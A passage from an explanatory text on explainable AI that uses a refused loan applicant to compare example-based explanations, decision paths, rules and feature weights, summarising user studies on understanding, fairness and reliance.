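The past cases the bank should show Ana depend on what it means by an "example". Researchers use the word for the case most similar to hers, a typical case (a prototype), a training case that influenced the model, or a precedent in the legal sense.

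### Nearest neighbours and typical cases

A nearest neighbour is the past case at the smallest distance from the new one. The bank can reuse the distance from the counterfactual search, which divides each difference by the feature's MAD, a measure of how much it varies among past applicants. With MADs of 1 missed payment, 10 percentage points and 8,000 of income, the distances from Ana are

A: 0/1 + 2/10 + 2,000/8,000 = 0.45

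B: 1/1 + 2/10 + 3,000/8,000 = 1.575

C: 0/1 + 1/10 + 9,000/8,000 = 1.225.

A is clearly the nearest. But the MADs might be 2 points for debt ratio and 20,000 for income at a bank whose applicants have similar debt ratios and very different incomes. A's distance would then be 1.1 and C's 0.95, so Ana's nearest neighbour would be C, whom the same tree approved.

This calculation doesn't use the tree, so the distances would be the same if the bank used a neural network or decided at random. They show which applicants resemble Ana, but not how the model reached its decision. Distances between a neural network's internal representations of the cases reflect some of what the model has learned, but they still don't show which features decided the outcome.

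Case-based reasoning systems are an exception because they decide a new case by finding a similar past case and reusing or adapting its outcome. The case they display is therefore the one they used. For this reason, *Cases are King*, by Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, describes such systems as intrinsically interpretable.

A prototype is a case that is typical of a whole group, such as everyone the bank refused. One simple way to find it is to add up each refused applicant's distances to all the others and choose the person with the smallest total. Chen, Liao and colleagues explain in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) that prototypes can help people understand why a model puts a case in a particular class. Neighbours can also reveal how the model makes mistakes if they are shown with both its predictions and the true outcomes.

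A prototype of the bank's refusals could be useless to Ana. If most refused applicants had missed several payments, the prototype might have three missed payments and a debt ratio of 30%. The tree would have refused that applicant for a reason that doesn't apply to Ana. Prototypes explain more when they are part of the model. Some neural networks classify a case by comparing it with prototypes learned in training, and *Evaluating Explainable AI* tested such a model with people.

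### Training cases that influenced the model

A training case is influential if the model would have decided differently without it. The direct way to measure this is to remove the case, retrain the model and compare the two outputs.

Suppose the bank's learning program set the income threshold using past borrowers with fewer than two missed payments and a high debt ratio. In that group, everyone who defaulted earned 49,000 or less and everyone who repaid earned 51,000 or more, so the program put the threshold halfway between, at 50,000. The bank then removes the one defaulter who earned 49,000 and retrains the tree. If the highest earner among the remaining defaulters made 31,000, the threshold falls to 41,000 and the new tree approves Ana.

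Ana's refusal depended on that single borrower. Applicants A, B and C had no influence, because they applied after the bank had trained the tree. Yet the influential borrower may be very different from Ana, with a debt ratio of 80%, for example. Hearing about this person wouldn't help her get a loan, but it could help a developer discover that her refusal resulted from a clerical error, such as a mistyped income for that borrower.

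Retraining a large model once for every training case takes too long, so researchers often estimate the effect with influence functions. For a model trained on *n* cases, removing case *z* changes the error on case *x* by approximately

(1/*n*) × *g*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*).

Here *g* is the slope of the model's error on a case as its internal numbers change, and *H* describes the curvature of the average error over the training data. The result is large when adjusting the model to fit *z* also strongly affects its error on *x*. An ordinary decision tree has no such slopes, so the bank would have to retrain it to measure influence. Unlike a decision path, which shows what the finished model did with Ana's details, influence describes how training shaped the model.

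### Precedents

Courts that follow precedent need more than a resemblance. *Result model* is the name for one account of how past cases bind later ones, which Horty introduced and *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) summarizes. A past case forces the same outcome in a new case if every difference between them makes the new case at least as strong in favour of that outcome. For refusals, the rule is:

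if the bank refused applicant *p*, and the new applicant has at least as many missed payments, at least as high a debt ratio and no more income than *p*, then refuse.

Refusing applicant A doesn't commit the bank to refusing Ana, because he had as many missed payments as she did but owed more and earned less. B was better off than Ana on every count and the tree still rejected B, so the case for refusing Ana is even stronger. Lawyers call this *a fortiori* reasoning.

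Ana can also learn things from B that her decision path obscures. B had a clean payment record, so Ana can infer that a clean record wouldn't have got her the loan either. She can see that a debt ratio of 43% and an income of 45,000 are not enough. But B is the furthest of the three applicants on the first distance scale, so a program that used that scale and displayed only the nearest neighbour would not show her the best precedent.

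The inference from B to Ana is certain only because, in this tree, more missed payments or a higher debt ratio never help an applicant and a higher income never hurts. If a model sometimes favoured people with a missed payment, it could refuse B and approve Ana.

Past cases can also conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which one precedent requires a decision for the plaintiff in a new case and another for the defendant. It proposes resolving such conflicts by the dates of the precedents and the rank of the courts. Decisions from the bank's tree can't conflict in this way, but records of who repaid can, because some people in good financial shape default and some in worse shape repay.

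Lawyers also argue about whether a precedent applies, and *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* uses that kind of argument to explain machine-learning decisions. If the bank cites A, Ana can answer that he owed more and earned less than she does, but she can't say the same of B.

But people don't always prefer the stronger precedent. Gates and colleagues describe a study by Doyle and colleagues in which a hand-written formula chose cases closer to the decision boundary, just as B is closer than Ana. Participants preferred these cases for decisions about treating bronchiolitis, but not in two other domains, including judging whether drinkers were over the legal alcohol limit.

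### What the reader has to work out

C is the only one of the three who got the loan, so Ana may look at C's case to see what she should change. C's debt ratio was one point lower than hers and C's income was 9,000 higher. The comparison doesn't show which difference mattered, so Ana could reasonably start by paying off a little debt. But the tree would still reject her if she only lowered her debt ratio to C's, whereas it would approve her if she only raised her income to C's.

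A similarity can mislead as easily as a difference. Gates and colleagues cite McSherry's point that when two cases share a feature that counts against an outcome, the match may not strengthen the case for that outcome. Ana and A have each missed only one payment, which makes A look closer to her but is no reason to refuse either of them.

One remedy would be to show Ana both A and C, so that she could compare a refusal with an approval. Gates and colleagues tested a similar idea with 89 people, most of whom had a background in science or technology. Each person saw 12 predictions of whether someone leaving a pub was over the alcohol limit. The explanation for each prediction was the most similar past case. It appeared alone, with a table or text summarising the similarities, or with the most similar case that had the opposite outcome.

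Participants rated the version with the opposite case lowest for giving good information, being convincing and earning their trust, usually by a quarter to half a point on five-point scales. The researchers had expected the opposite case to help. But about half of the predictions were wrong, and the study didn't test whether participants could tell which ones. When a prediction is wrong, a less convincing explanation may be better. C makes Ana's refusal look less inevitable than A does, and shows her more accurately how close the decision was.

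Past cases cannot show that the decision was right, however they are chosen. The bank refused A and B, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid. If the income threshold is too high, refusing them was the same mistake. The problem is worse if the past decisions came from loan officers who treated some groups unfairly, because each unfair refusal can then be used to justify another.

### Whether people consider these explanations fair

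Past cases can be persuasive explanations. In an experiment that Gates and colleagues call a landmark, Cunningham and colleagues found that people judged predictions about drinkers' alcohol levels much more convincing when they were explained by a past case than by a rule. Studies of fairness have been less favourable to past cases.

Binns and colleagues followed their laboratory interviews with two online experiments. They compared a similar past case with three other explanations: the influence of each input, the changes that would have reversed the decision, and statistics about people of the same age, sex or income. In the first experiment, 325 people each judged 12 decisions and saw only one kind of explanation or none. The kind of explanation made little difference to how just they thought the decisions were.

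In the second experiment, 65 people saw several lenders or insurers turn down the same person, each with a different kind of explanation. This time, participants judged decisions explained by a past case more harshly than those explained by a list of changes that would have altered the result. They considered the factors less appropriate, the process less fair and, for loans, the outcome less deserved.

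Comments from the laboratory study suggest why. One participant said that an employee's poor performance after a promotion didn't mean the next candidate would perform badly, since other things could have affected the result. Another wanted the lender to look at the applicant's ability to repay, not "characteristics of others who couldn't pay back the loan". The second objection applies to almost any statistical model, but it is easy to notice when the explanation cites a particular past customer.

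An applicant usually gets one letter from one bank, which is closer to the first experiment, but Binns and colleagues point out that people who apply to several lenders may see different kinds of explanation. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, without using a real model, and the texts differed in length and format.

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) generated the same four kinds of explanation from a real model. They trained it on the COMPAS data from Broward County, and it predicted whether defendants would reoffend with about 67% accuracy. Each of 160 online workers saw one kind of explanation and rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. The case-based explanation usually gave the percentage of past defendants with identical details whose outcome matched the prediction. If no past defendant had identical details, it described the most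 similar one.

Participants rated case-based explanations slightly less fair than two kinds that described the model or its data as a whole, after the researchers adjusted for participants' views on machine learning and the use of race. The evidence for this difference is weak (*p* = 0.06 and 0.08). Some participants complained that they learned little about how the software reached its conclusion. Others thought the past cases were not enough evidence, including one who noted that only 22 past defendants were identical and that little more than half of them had reoffended.

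That participant had noticed a weakness. For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical past defendants had the predicted outcome. For 24%, the share was between 45% and 55%, which hardly supports a prediction either way. A low fairness rating in such a case may be a sensible response to an uncertain prediction. A general list of the features the model weighs most heavily would not have revealed this uncertainty.

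Case-based explanations could also help expose discrimination. Dodge and colleagues found 23 test cases in which changing only the defendant's race changed the original model's prediction, and all were very close to its decision boundary. Participants rated such predictions less fair than others. The gap was somewhat larger with case-based explanations than with a list of each feature's influence, though again the evidence was weak (*p* = 0.07).

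### Past cases as a check on the model

Someone deciding whether to follow a model's advice can also look at how often the model was wrong about past cases. Chen and colleagues observed this in a study of 26 people who thought aloud as they worked. Half used census data such as age, occupation and education to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000. The other half read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options.

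Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases again with an AI's predictions. For eight cases they also saw importance scores from LIME, and for the other eight they saw the two nearest neighbours from the training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong, so its accuracy on the 16 cases was 62.5%.

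| Who decided | Correct on income | Correct on professions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Person with AI and importance scores | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Person with AI and past examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

With examples, people did better than they or the AI did alone. They couldn't have done this by copying the nearest neighbour's true answer. Chen and colleagues calculate that copying would have been right 63% of the time on the income task and 60% on the professions task.

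The difference came mainly from cases where the AI was wrong. Importance scores made people more likely to repeat its mistakes, while examples left their accuracy about the same as when they worked alone. The most useful warning was seeing that the AI had got both neighbours wrong. This never happened when the AI's prediction was right, and participants who saw it usually became more confident in their own judgement.

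Examples also interfered less with people's intuition than coloured highlights, which drew their attention to particular words in a biography. Participants could read the biography first and consult the examples afterwards. Some learned new clues from the examples. One participant changed their answer from "psychologist" to "teacher" after noticing an organization that also appeared in one of the example biographies.

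Importance scores did better than examples in one situation, when the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong. On the profession task, people then corrected themselves 72% of the time with importance scores and 58% with examples. An explanation that makes people more willing to overrule a model will sometimes lead them to overrule it when it is right.

Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. Only 13 people did each task, most had experience with machine learning, and no one saw the AI's predictions without an explanation. Part of the gain over working alone could therefore have come from the predictions, or from seeing the cases a second time. The comparison with importance scores is more informative, but Wang and Yin had earlier found the reverse, that importance scores helped people more than examples did in deciding when to rely on a model.

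A loan officer would also find this check harder to use, because a bank doesn't learn whether the people it refuses would have repaid. The officer reviewing Ana's refusal could find out whether C defaulted, but not whether the tree was wrong about A or B.

### From the example to the case, one step at a time

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, use a method from property valuation to address the other difficulty, knowing which differences matter. An appraiser starts with the sale price of a similar house, called a comparable, and adjusts it for each difference from the house being valued.

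One of their examples starts with a house that sold for $600,000:

1. Reducing the living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet lowers the price by $76,800.
2. Improving the condition from 3 to 4 on a rating scale raises it by $2,800.
3. Moving the house from 2.39 to 2.34 miles from downtown raises it by $44,800, to about $570,700.

The same procedure brings a second house down from $710,000 to $662,300. The final estimate is an average weighted by similarity:

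estimate = the sum of (similarity × adjusted price) / the sum of similarities.

With similarities of 46% and 54%, this gives about $620,200. A reader can also question a single step. The third step adds almost $45,000 for moving a house about 80 metres, which looks suspicious. An unadjusted average would not have shown this.

The method finds the adjustments by fitting a chain of straight lines to the model's predictions between the two houses. It penalizes traces that change many features in one step, change the same feature twice, reverse direction or take very uneven steps. These penalties make a trace easier to read but less faithful to the model. The model's predictions for the first comparable and the new house differ by $49,800, but the three adjustments add up to a drop of only $29,300.

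The idea solves Ana's problem with C, whom the tree approved. If C's debt ratio rises from 44% to 45%, the tree still approves. If C's income then also falls from 51,000 to 42,000, the tree refuses, so income made the difference.

The order of the steps can change the explanation, as in a Shapley calculation. Suppose another approved applicant had one missed payment, a debt ratio of 38% and an income of 52,000. If the trace changes the debt ratio first, the decision flips when income falls, but if it changes income first, the decision flips when the debt ratio rises. Ana would need both traces to see that the decision depends on both features.

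Zhang and colleagues tested their method with 330 people, who estimated house prices or salaries using one to four past examples. Each person saw one of four versions: unadjusted examples, a linear formula fitted to them, examples with a single set of linear adjustments, or examples with step-by-step traces. They gave a range they were 90% confident contained the true value.

People with traces made smaller errors than the others (*p* < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (*p* = 0.0008), while the other three groups did not differ reliably. Errors fell when people had two examples instead of one, but rose when they had four instead of three.

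The experiment shows that traces helped people estimate prices and salaries, but it does not show that people understood the model better. The screen displayed the combined estimate, and the trace method's estimates were the most accurate in the researchers' computer tests, so anyone who copied the number would have done best with traces. One participant in an earlier study of 25 students described doing much the same with a simpler version, checking that the adjustments went in a sensible direction and then following the price shown. The researchers also asked participants to estimate the true value rather than the model's prediction, and they included no group without an explanation.

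Five property professionals interviewed by Zhang and colleagues liked changing one feature at a time because it matches how they work. One warned that the houses in the middle of a trace have no real market price, so each further step may add uncertainty. This matters less for Ana. She wants to know what the tree would decide, and the bank can get an exact answer by running the tree on an imaginary applicant.

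## Whether decision paths are the easiest to follow

Decision trees have a reputation for being easy to read. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, cite four earlier works that rank trees and rules as the most comprehensible kinds of model. Someone who accepts that ranking will probably also think that a decision path is the easiest explanation to follow. The argument runs like this:

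1. The path is the model's own procedure.
2. Each step is a single comparison and needs no arithmetic.
3. The path is short.
4. Therefore, a person can repeat and check the decision more easily with a path than with any other kind of explanation.

All three premises are true of Ana's path. She can compare 1 with 2, 45% with 40% and 42,000 with 50,000, and she will reach the same refusal as the bank.

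The three premises are not true of every path. If the tree is a surrogate, the path isn't the model's own procedure, and some paths are long and include many tests that made no difference. The premises also describe only decision paths, so they don't show that paths are easier to follow than other explanations. Someone could accept all three and still find a chart of feature importance easier.

"Repeat and check" is also vague. It could mean applying a tree while looking at it, remembering the tree later, noticing that a decision is wrong, or working out what would change the decision. Experiments have tested all of these, and rules work much better for some than for others.

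### Rules for sorting email

Some of the most favourable evidence comes from Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*. They took 122 messages from the mailbox of an employee of the energy company Enron, who had filed them in four folders. Two learning programs then sorted the same messages, and 13 students with no background in computer science looked at the results on paper. The students saw three kinds of explanation:

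- A rule, such as one that files everything from a certain sender under "Resumé". The printout put the rule that had applied above all the other rules.
- Keywords, with up to five words that counted in favour of the folder and up to five that counted against it.
- A similar message, with up to five shared words outlined. This was the training message whose removal would have weakened the prediction most.

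Each student spent 15 minutes with each kind of explanation, correcting the program's choices and suggesting improvements. They then predicted where the program would file a new message. Nearly all got this right after seeing rules or keywords, but only 4 of the 13 did after seeing similar messages, about as many as would be expected from guessing among four folders.

The students also had to explain why the program had filed another message as it did. When they had been using rules, most answered with a rule, and some came close to the real one. Nearly all could name keywords, but only three came close to a correct answer when they had been using similar messages.

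Nine students ranked rules as the easiest to understand, three chose keywords and one chose similar messages. This supports the view that rules are easier than past examples. It doesn't show that rules are easier than keywords, a simple form of feature importance, because the prediction test had only one question per format and almost everyone passed with both rules and keywords. Keywords may also have ranked lower because of how they looked on the page. Several students couldn't understand the list of words that counted against a folder, and Stumpf and colleagues suggest that leaving it out might help.

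The students cared about more than ease of understanding. Only seven liked rules best overall. One preferred similar messages to "spitting a bunch of rules with no reason behind it".

### Naming the decisive factor

A rule can be easy to remember but of little use on a new case. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) asked 45 people to imagine they had type 1 diabetes. A fictional system advised them to take more or less insulin than usual. Each situation listed three facts, such as how long the person had slept, how much exercise they planned and how warm it was, and the advice depended on one of them.

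One group saw rules that gave the threshold for the advice and for the alternative. A second group saw two past situations, one on each side of the threshold, and a third group saw no explanation. After 18 situations, everyone received 30 new ones without advice and had to predict what the system would recommend and which fact it would base the recommendation on.

People who had seen rules were better than both other groups at naming the decisive fact (*p* < 0.001), but not significantly better at predicting the advice (*p* = 0.264).

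The researchers give two possible reasons. The system's behaviour was fairly intuitive, so even people without explanations named the right fact almost 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Participants also said they found it hard to apply what they had learned to new situations, and several wanted to know why a rule held. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest improvement.

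People who were shown rules rated their own understanding of the system higher than people who were given no explanation. But across all participants, these ratings had practically no correlation with success at predicting the system's advice (*r* = −0.007). Rules may have a reputation for being easy to follow partly because they make people feel that they understand the system.

A second experiment, with 45 new participants, tested whether an explanation helps people notice bad advice. The system now used some wrong thresholds. For example, it recommended less insulin only if the person planned more than 20 minutes of exercise, when the correct threshold was 17. Its advice was wrong a third of the time. Participants received feedback during the practice round so they could learn when not to trust it.

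Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often, although the evidence for rules was weak (*p* = 0.049, after the researchers excluded one unusual participant). Neither led to significantly more correct decisions. People who see a threshold of 20 minutes can't tell from it that it should have been 17, just as Ana can't tell from her path whether 50,000 is a sensible limit.

### The same tests in a different layout

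The steps of a path are simple comparisons however the bank presents them, but some presentations are easier to use than others. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, compared four:

- binary decision trees, in which every question has two possible answers
- "if … then" rules
- oblique rules, whose conditions combine several features in a formula
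- decision tables, which list the possible combinations of conditions with their outcomes.

The bank's tree looks like this as a decision table:

| Missed payments | Debt ratio | Income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | Any | Any | Refuse |
| 0 or 1 | 40% or less | Any | Approve |
| 0 or 1 | Above 40% | 50,000 or more | Approve |
| 0 or 1 | Above 40% | Below 50,000 | Refuse |

Participants answered more accurately, faster and with more confidence when they used decision tables than with any other format, and they voted tables the easiest to use. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats. They had to classify cases, check statements against a model and decide whether two models were equivalent.

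This is evidence against tree diagrams, but not really against decision paths. Each row of the bank's table is a complete path, with the same tests and outcome as in the tree. The table puts each feature in its own column, so Ana can look up her row instead of following the branches. The advantage probably shrinks as the model grows, since a tree with 254 paths would need a table with 254 rows.

Piltaver and colleagues also asked people to compare ways of presenting a tree, on a scale from −3 to 3. Participants rated a diagram an average of 2.31 points above a plain-text version of the same tree, the largest difference the researchers found. They rated meaningful names for the features and classes 1.54 points above meaningless ones.

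People also took longer to check negative statements against a tree than positive ones, made more mistakes and found the questions harder. Negative wording had a larger effect than making the tree bigger or the relevant path longer. Ana's answers to the bank's three questions are all "no", so a program that simply printed them would output that her debt ratio is "not 40% or less" and her income is "not at least 50,000". The equivalent phrases "above 40%" and "below 50,000" should be easier to read.

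### How long a path people can follow

Piltaver and colleagues mainly studied what makes a tree hard to use, and comparing layouts was a small part of their study. They recruited 69 people, mostly data-mining researchers and informatics students, and 52 completed all 98 questions. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals, birds and fish, so that everyone would know the subject. The trees were small, with 3 to 11 leaves (the points where paths end).

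| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Say which facts must change, must stay the same or don't matter for the tree to choose a different class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Find an unusual property, such as birds that can't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

The first result is good evidence for the argument, because people given a small tree hardly ever made mistakes. The second task is closer to what Ana needs. It was clearly harder, although some of the extra time was spent on mouse clicks. Experts answered 96% of these questions correctly and students 83%. Loan applicants would probably be more like the students than the experts, and many would have less training than either.

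The most important influence on how quickly people answered and how hard they found the question was how far down the tree they had to go. The researchers compared classification questions that were alike except that one required going a level deeper. The deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and people rated it significantly harder in 16 of 18. The extra level didn't affect accuracy in trees of this size, though it might in larger ones.

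This also means that one tree can produce explanations of very different difficulty. Omar's path has one test and Ana's has three, although Omar's leaves out the second reason he was refused. The size of the rest of the tree matters less to them than to someone who has to understand all of it. For whole trees, the number of leaves closely tracked how hard people found them, with a correlation of 0.97 across the 11 trees in the study.

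Piltaver and colleagues caution against applying their results to large trees. Their deepest tree had seven levels, while the thyroid tree that Izza and colleagues examined had a path of length 40. People may not be able to follow a path that long as reliably as Piltaver's participants classified animals.

### Predicting a model from rules or from weights

Several experiments have compared rules with feature importance, and their results conflict. In Ribeiro and colleagues' test, students who used anchors were rarely wrong, but they could answer "I don't know" and often did. Hase and Bansal removed that option in *Evaluating Explainable AI*.

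They tested 32 undergraduates, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted whether a neural network would say that a person earned more than $50,000. Others predicted whether a network would judge a film review to be positive. In the forward simulation, the procedure was as follows:

1. Participants studied 16 cases with the network's predictions but no explanations.
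2. They predicted the network's output on new cases, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 cases again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the output on the same new cases as before.

In the counterfactual simulation test, participants predicted the network's output on an altered version of a case, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. Both tests used equal numbers of cases that the network got right and wrong, so participants couldn't do well just by giving the true answer.

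On the income data, they were correct about 71% of the time before they saw explanations. The table shows how much their accuracy changed afterwards, with both tests combined.

| Explanation | Change in percentage points | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | 0.014 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | 0.234 |
| A series of changes leading to a different prediction | +5.3 | 0.271 |
| A typical case | +1.7 | 0.711 |
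| A combination of all four | +0.3 | 0.952 |

Only LIME, which gives each feature a weight, was clearly better than no explanation. This doesn't show that LIME was better than anchors, because the difference between them was about 6 points and each estimate had a margin of error of almost 9. On the film reviews, neither clearly helped.

One of the reviews shows why an anchor can fail. It called a film "bittersweet", and according to the anchor, this word was enough for a positive prediction. The altered version used "teary" instead, so the anchor no longer applied, and participants could not use it to predict the network's output.

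A single decision path has the same limitation. Ana's path determines the outcome only for people whose answers to the bank's three questions match hers, so it doesn't show what would happen to someone with a ratio of 35%. A person who has to predict other decisions needs the whole tree.

The series of changes also explained the decision step by step, altering one feature at a time and showing how strongly the network favoured each answer after every change. It didn't clearly help either, so presenting an explanation in steps doesn't seem to be enough to make a model predictable.

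### Mushrooms and wine

Other comparisons have had mixed results. One large experiment found that people could apply decision trees to single cases more easily than logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features. Another found that feature weights helped people edit text to change a model's prediction. Rawshan, Wang and Lim review these results in *Rules or Weights?* and report a larger experiment of their own.

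They trained one neural network to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and another to tell good wine from bad, each from six features. Participants saw the classes only as "Type 1" and "Type 2", so that knowing about mushrooms or wine wouldn't help. To explain each network, the researchers trained two kinds of surrogate:

- Rules: a decision tree with two or three levels.
- Weights: a linear formula with three or six features, each multiplied by a fixed number.

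The researchers chose the cases so that each surrogate agreed with its network 90% of the time. Each of the 340 online participants saw rules, weights or a random mixture of the two. First they predicted the network's decision in 40 cases and learned after each one whether they were right. Then they tried to reverse 40 decisions by changing one feature as little as possible, without feedback. In both parts, they saw the explanation for only some of the cases.

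The participants who used rules saw the whole tree. The tutorial had highlighted one path as an example, but during the prediction task they had to find the right path themselves. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether people can repeat a tree's procedure, but it doesn't measure how easily they can read a path already picked out for them, as Ana would.

Neither format won everywhere. These were the clear differences between them:

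| Task | Data | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the decision with the explanation in view | Mushrooms | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the decision from memory | Wine | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Reverse the decision | Wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

The researchers think rules did well on mushrooms partly because the mushroom tree had two fewer leaves than the wine tree. The features also affected the mushroom decisions less linearly. A tree can represent a sudden jump at a threshold, which a linear formula can't do because equal increases in a feature always have the same effect.

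When the tree disappeared from the screen, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. Guessing would have given 50%. People who used weights did about as well from memory as with the formula in front of them. So a tree is easy to follow mainly while people can see it.

Following the tree perfectly would have matched the network in 90% of cases, but people scored well below that even with the tree in view. If their mistakes were unrelated to the tree's errors, they reached the right leaf about 86% of the time for mushrooms and 81% for wine. Both figures are noticeably below the 97.6% in Piltaver and colleagues' study, whose participants knew more about trees and were classifying familiar animals. Some people in the mushroom and wine tasks may also have deliberately departed from the tree after learning that it was sometimes wrong.

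Adding a third level to the tree made no significant difference, and neither did adding three more features to the formula. This fits Piltaver and colleagues' finding that people take more time to follow a slightly longer path but are no less accurate.

The figures may be too optimistic about the general public, because the main experiment excluded another 300 people who failed a short comprehension test, and a bank can't exclude applicants who misread its letter. The test covered the screen layout and both kinds of explanation, so we can't tell from the failures whether trees were the problem.

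### How people read a tree and a formula

Rawshan and colleagues had earlier asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud while using the two formats, and identified seven strategies, three for predicting a decision and four for reversing one.

A loan formula makes the difference easier to see. Suppose the bank gave up its tree and instead multiplied income in thousands by 0.1, the debt ratio in percentage points by −0.1 and the number of missed payments by −1, and approved anyone whose total was above zero. Ana's total would be

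4.2 − 4.5 − 1 = −1.3,

so this model would refuse her too.

People predicted decisions in three ways:

- **Tracing the tree.** They compared a feature with its threshold, took the matching branch and repeated this until they reached a leaf.
- **Rough calculation.** They multiplied the features by their weights and added up the results, but rounded the numbers and ignored small contributions. Ana might notice that 4.2 and −4.5 nearly cancel out and that the missed payment decides the matter.
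- **Judging by eye.** They skipped the multiplication. The screen had a bar showing whether each value was high or low, and they combined this with their memory of whether the feature counted for or against the decision. Ana's debt ratio is high, which is bad, and her income is not high enough to make up for it.

The last strategy weakens the argument for paths because people can often use a formula without doing arithmetic, just as they can follow a path without it. Someone who remembers that width counts against a class and height counts for it can make a reasonable guess about many mushrooms. This strategy also explains why people didn't need to see the weights.

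Remembering a tree is harder. A full tree with three levels has seven tests and eight outcomes, and a person has to recall the right feature, its threshold and where each branch leads. One participant used a threshold of 0.56 instead of 0.72. Others forgot which feature came next.

Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer model of how people choose between these strategies and fitted it to each participant's answers. Its accuracy across the different conditions closely tracked that of real people (*r* = 0.91), and it gave an estimate of how well each strategy worked with the explanation in view:

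| Strategy | Mushrooms | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing the tree | 74.6% | 72.1% |
| Rough calculation | 64.6% | 48.6% |
| Judging by eye | 49.4% | 75.5% |

Tracing the tree was the only strategy that worked well on both datasets. The best way of using the formula depended on the data, and the worst was no better than guessing. The researchers suggest that rough calculation failed on the wine data because the numbers were larger and harder to add up mentally. This gives some support to the premise about arithmetic, since people who tried to calculate often got it wrong.

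The computer model also took about 9 seconds to trace a tree and 11 to use a formula. These times are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures because they rely on the researchers' assumptions that reading an item takes one second and a calculation takes two, rather than on timing participants.

### Working out what to change

With either format, people found it harder to reverse a decision than to predict one. People who used the formula sometimes worked backwards. To raise the total from −1.3 to just above zero, Ana would divide 1.3 by the income weight of 0.1 and find that she needs slightly more than 13,000 in extra income. Others picked a feature with a large weight and changed its value until the total felt different.

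People who used the tree moved a feature across one of the thresholds on the path, usually the first or the last. With both formats, some people repeated a change they had made before. This was quick but had the lowest success rate, because a change that works for one case may do nothing for another. The computer model suggests that people who used rules repeated an earlier change in about 43% of cases.

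Crossing a threshold doesn't always change the decision either. Ana could cross the first threshold on her path by missing a second payment and still be refused. A path shows where the thresholds are, but not what the decision would be if she crossed one.

This partly explains the poor result for rules on wine, where people reversed only 26.8% of decisions, but much of it seems to come from using a surrogate. In the simulations, crossing a threshold shown in the wine tree reversed the tree's decision 61.3% of the time but the network's only 33.2% of the time. For people who adjusted the formula by eye, the figures were much closer, at 55.8% and 50.3%.

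The tree agreed with the network on 90% of the original cases, but that doesn't guarantee agreement on the altered ones. Participants had to make the smallest change they could, which put the new case just past the tree's threshold, but the network's decision often changed at a different point. In the simulations, larger changes succeeded more often.

The wine result is therefore a strong reason not to give applicants advice from a surrogate tree, but a much weaker reason to avoid decision paths in general. When the tree is itself the model, a change that reverses the tree's decision also reverses the real one. In the study by Piltaver and colleagues, the trees were not surrogates for another model, and participants correctly said what would need to change 87.7% of the time. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is in the expected direction.

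None of these experiments compared a decision path with a counterfactual that gives ranges, the only format that clearly did better than no explanation in Röber and colleagues' study of house prices. The claim that decision paths are "easier than any other kind of explanation" therefore hasn't been tested against a strong alternative. For a tree like the bank's, though, a counterfactual with ranges is itself a path, so Ana could read it as easily as her own, and it would give her more information about what to do next.

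## Felt understanding, tested understanding and better decisions

A good explanation may make people feel that they understand a decision, enable them to predict what the model will decide, or help them use the model to make better decisions.

Suppose a loan officer reads Ana's decision path. The three short steps make sense, so the officer feels confident about understanding them. When asked about a similar applicant with an income of 48,000, the officer correctly predicts that the tree will refuse that loan too. But neither the feeling nor the prediction shows whether Ana would have repaid the loan, so the officer may be no better at deciding when to overrule the tree.

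Decisions can also improve without understanding. An officer who has never seen the tree but always follows its advice will make better decisions if it assesses borrowers more accurately than the officer does. Researchers therefore have to measure felt understanding, tested understanding and decision quality separately.

### How well people think they understand

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation. Their 286 participants answered multiple-choice questions about the preferences, plans or past actions of imaginary people. A virtual assistant suggested an answer to each question, and each participant saw only one kind of explanation for its suggestions. The assistant was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions.

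The researchers wrote the suggestions and explanations themselves, without using a model. This let them control the quality of the explanations, but it meant there was no real reasoning for participants to understand.

Afterwards, participants rated 30 statements from 1 to 7, including "I understood the agent's reasoning". The total could range from 30 to 210.

| Explanation | Average rating | Standard deviation |
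|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 | 24 |
| Case-based (three similar scenarios) | 172 | 18 |
| A sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 | 18 |
| Feature importance | 167 | 30 |
| Percentage of experts who chose each answer | 166 | 25 |
| Decision tree | 164 | 35 |
| None | 158 | 35 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 | 42 |

Few of these differences were statistically significant. People rated the probabilities lower than each of the other six kinds of explanation, and they rated counterfactuals higher than no explanation (*p* = 0.012). The 13-point gap between counterfactuals and decision trees could easily be due to chance.

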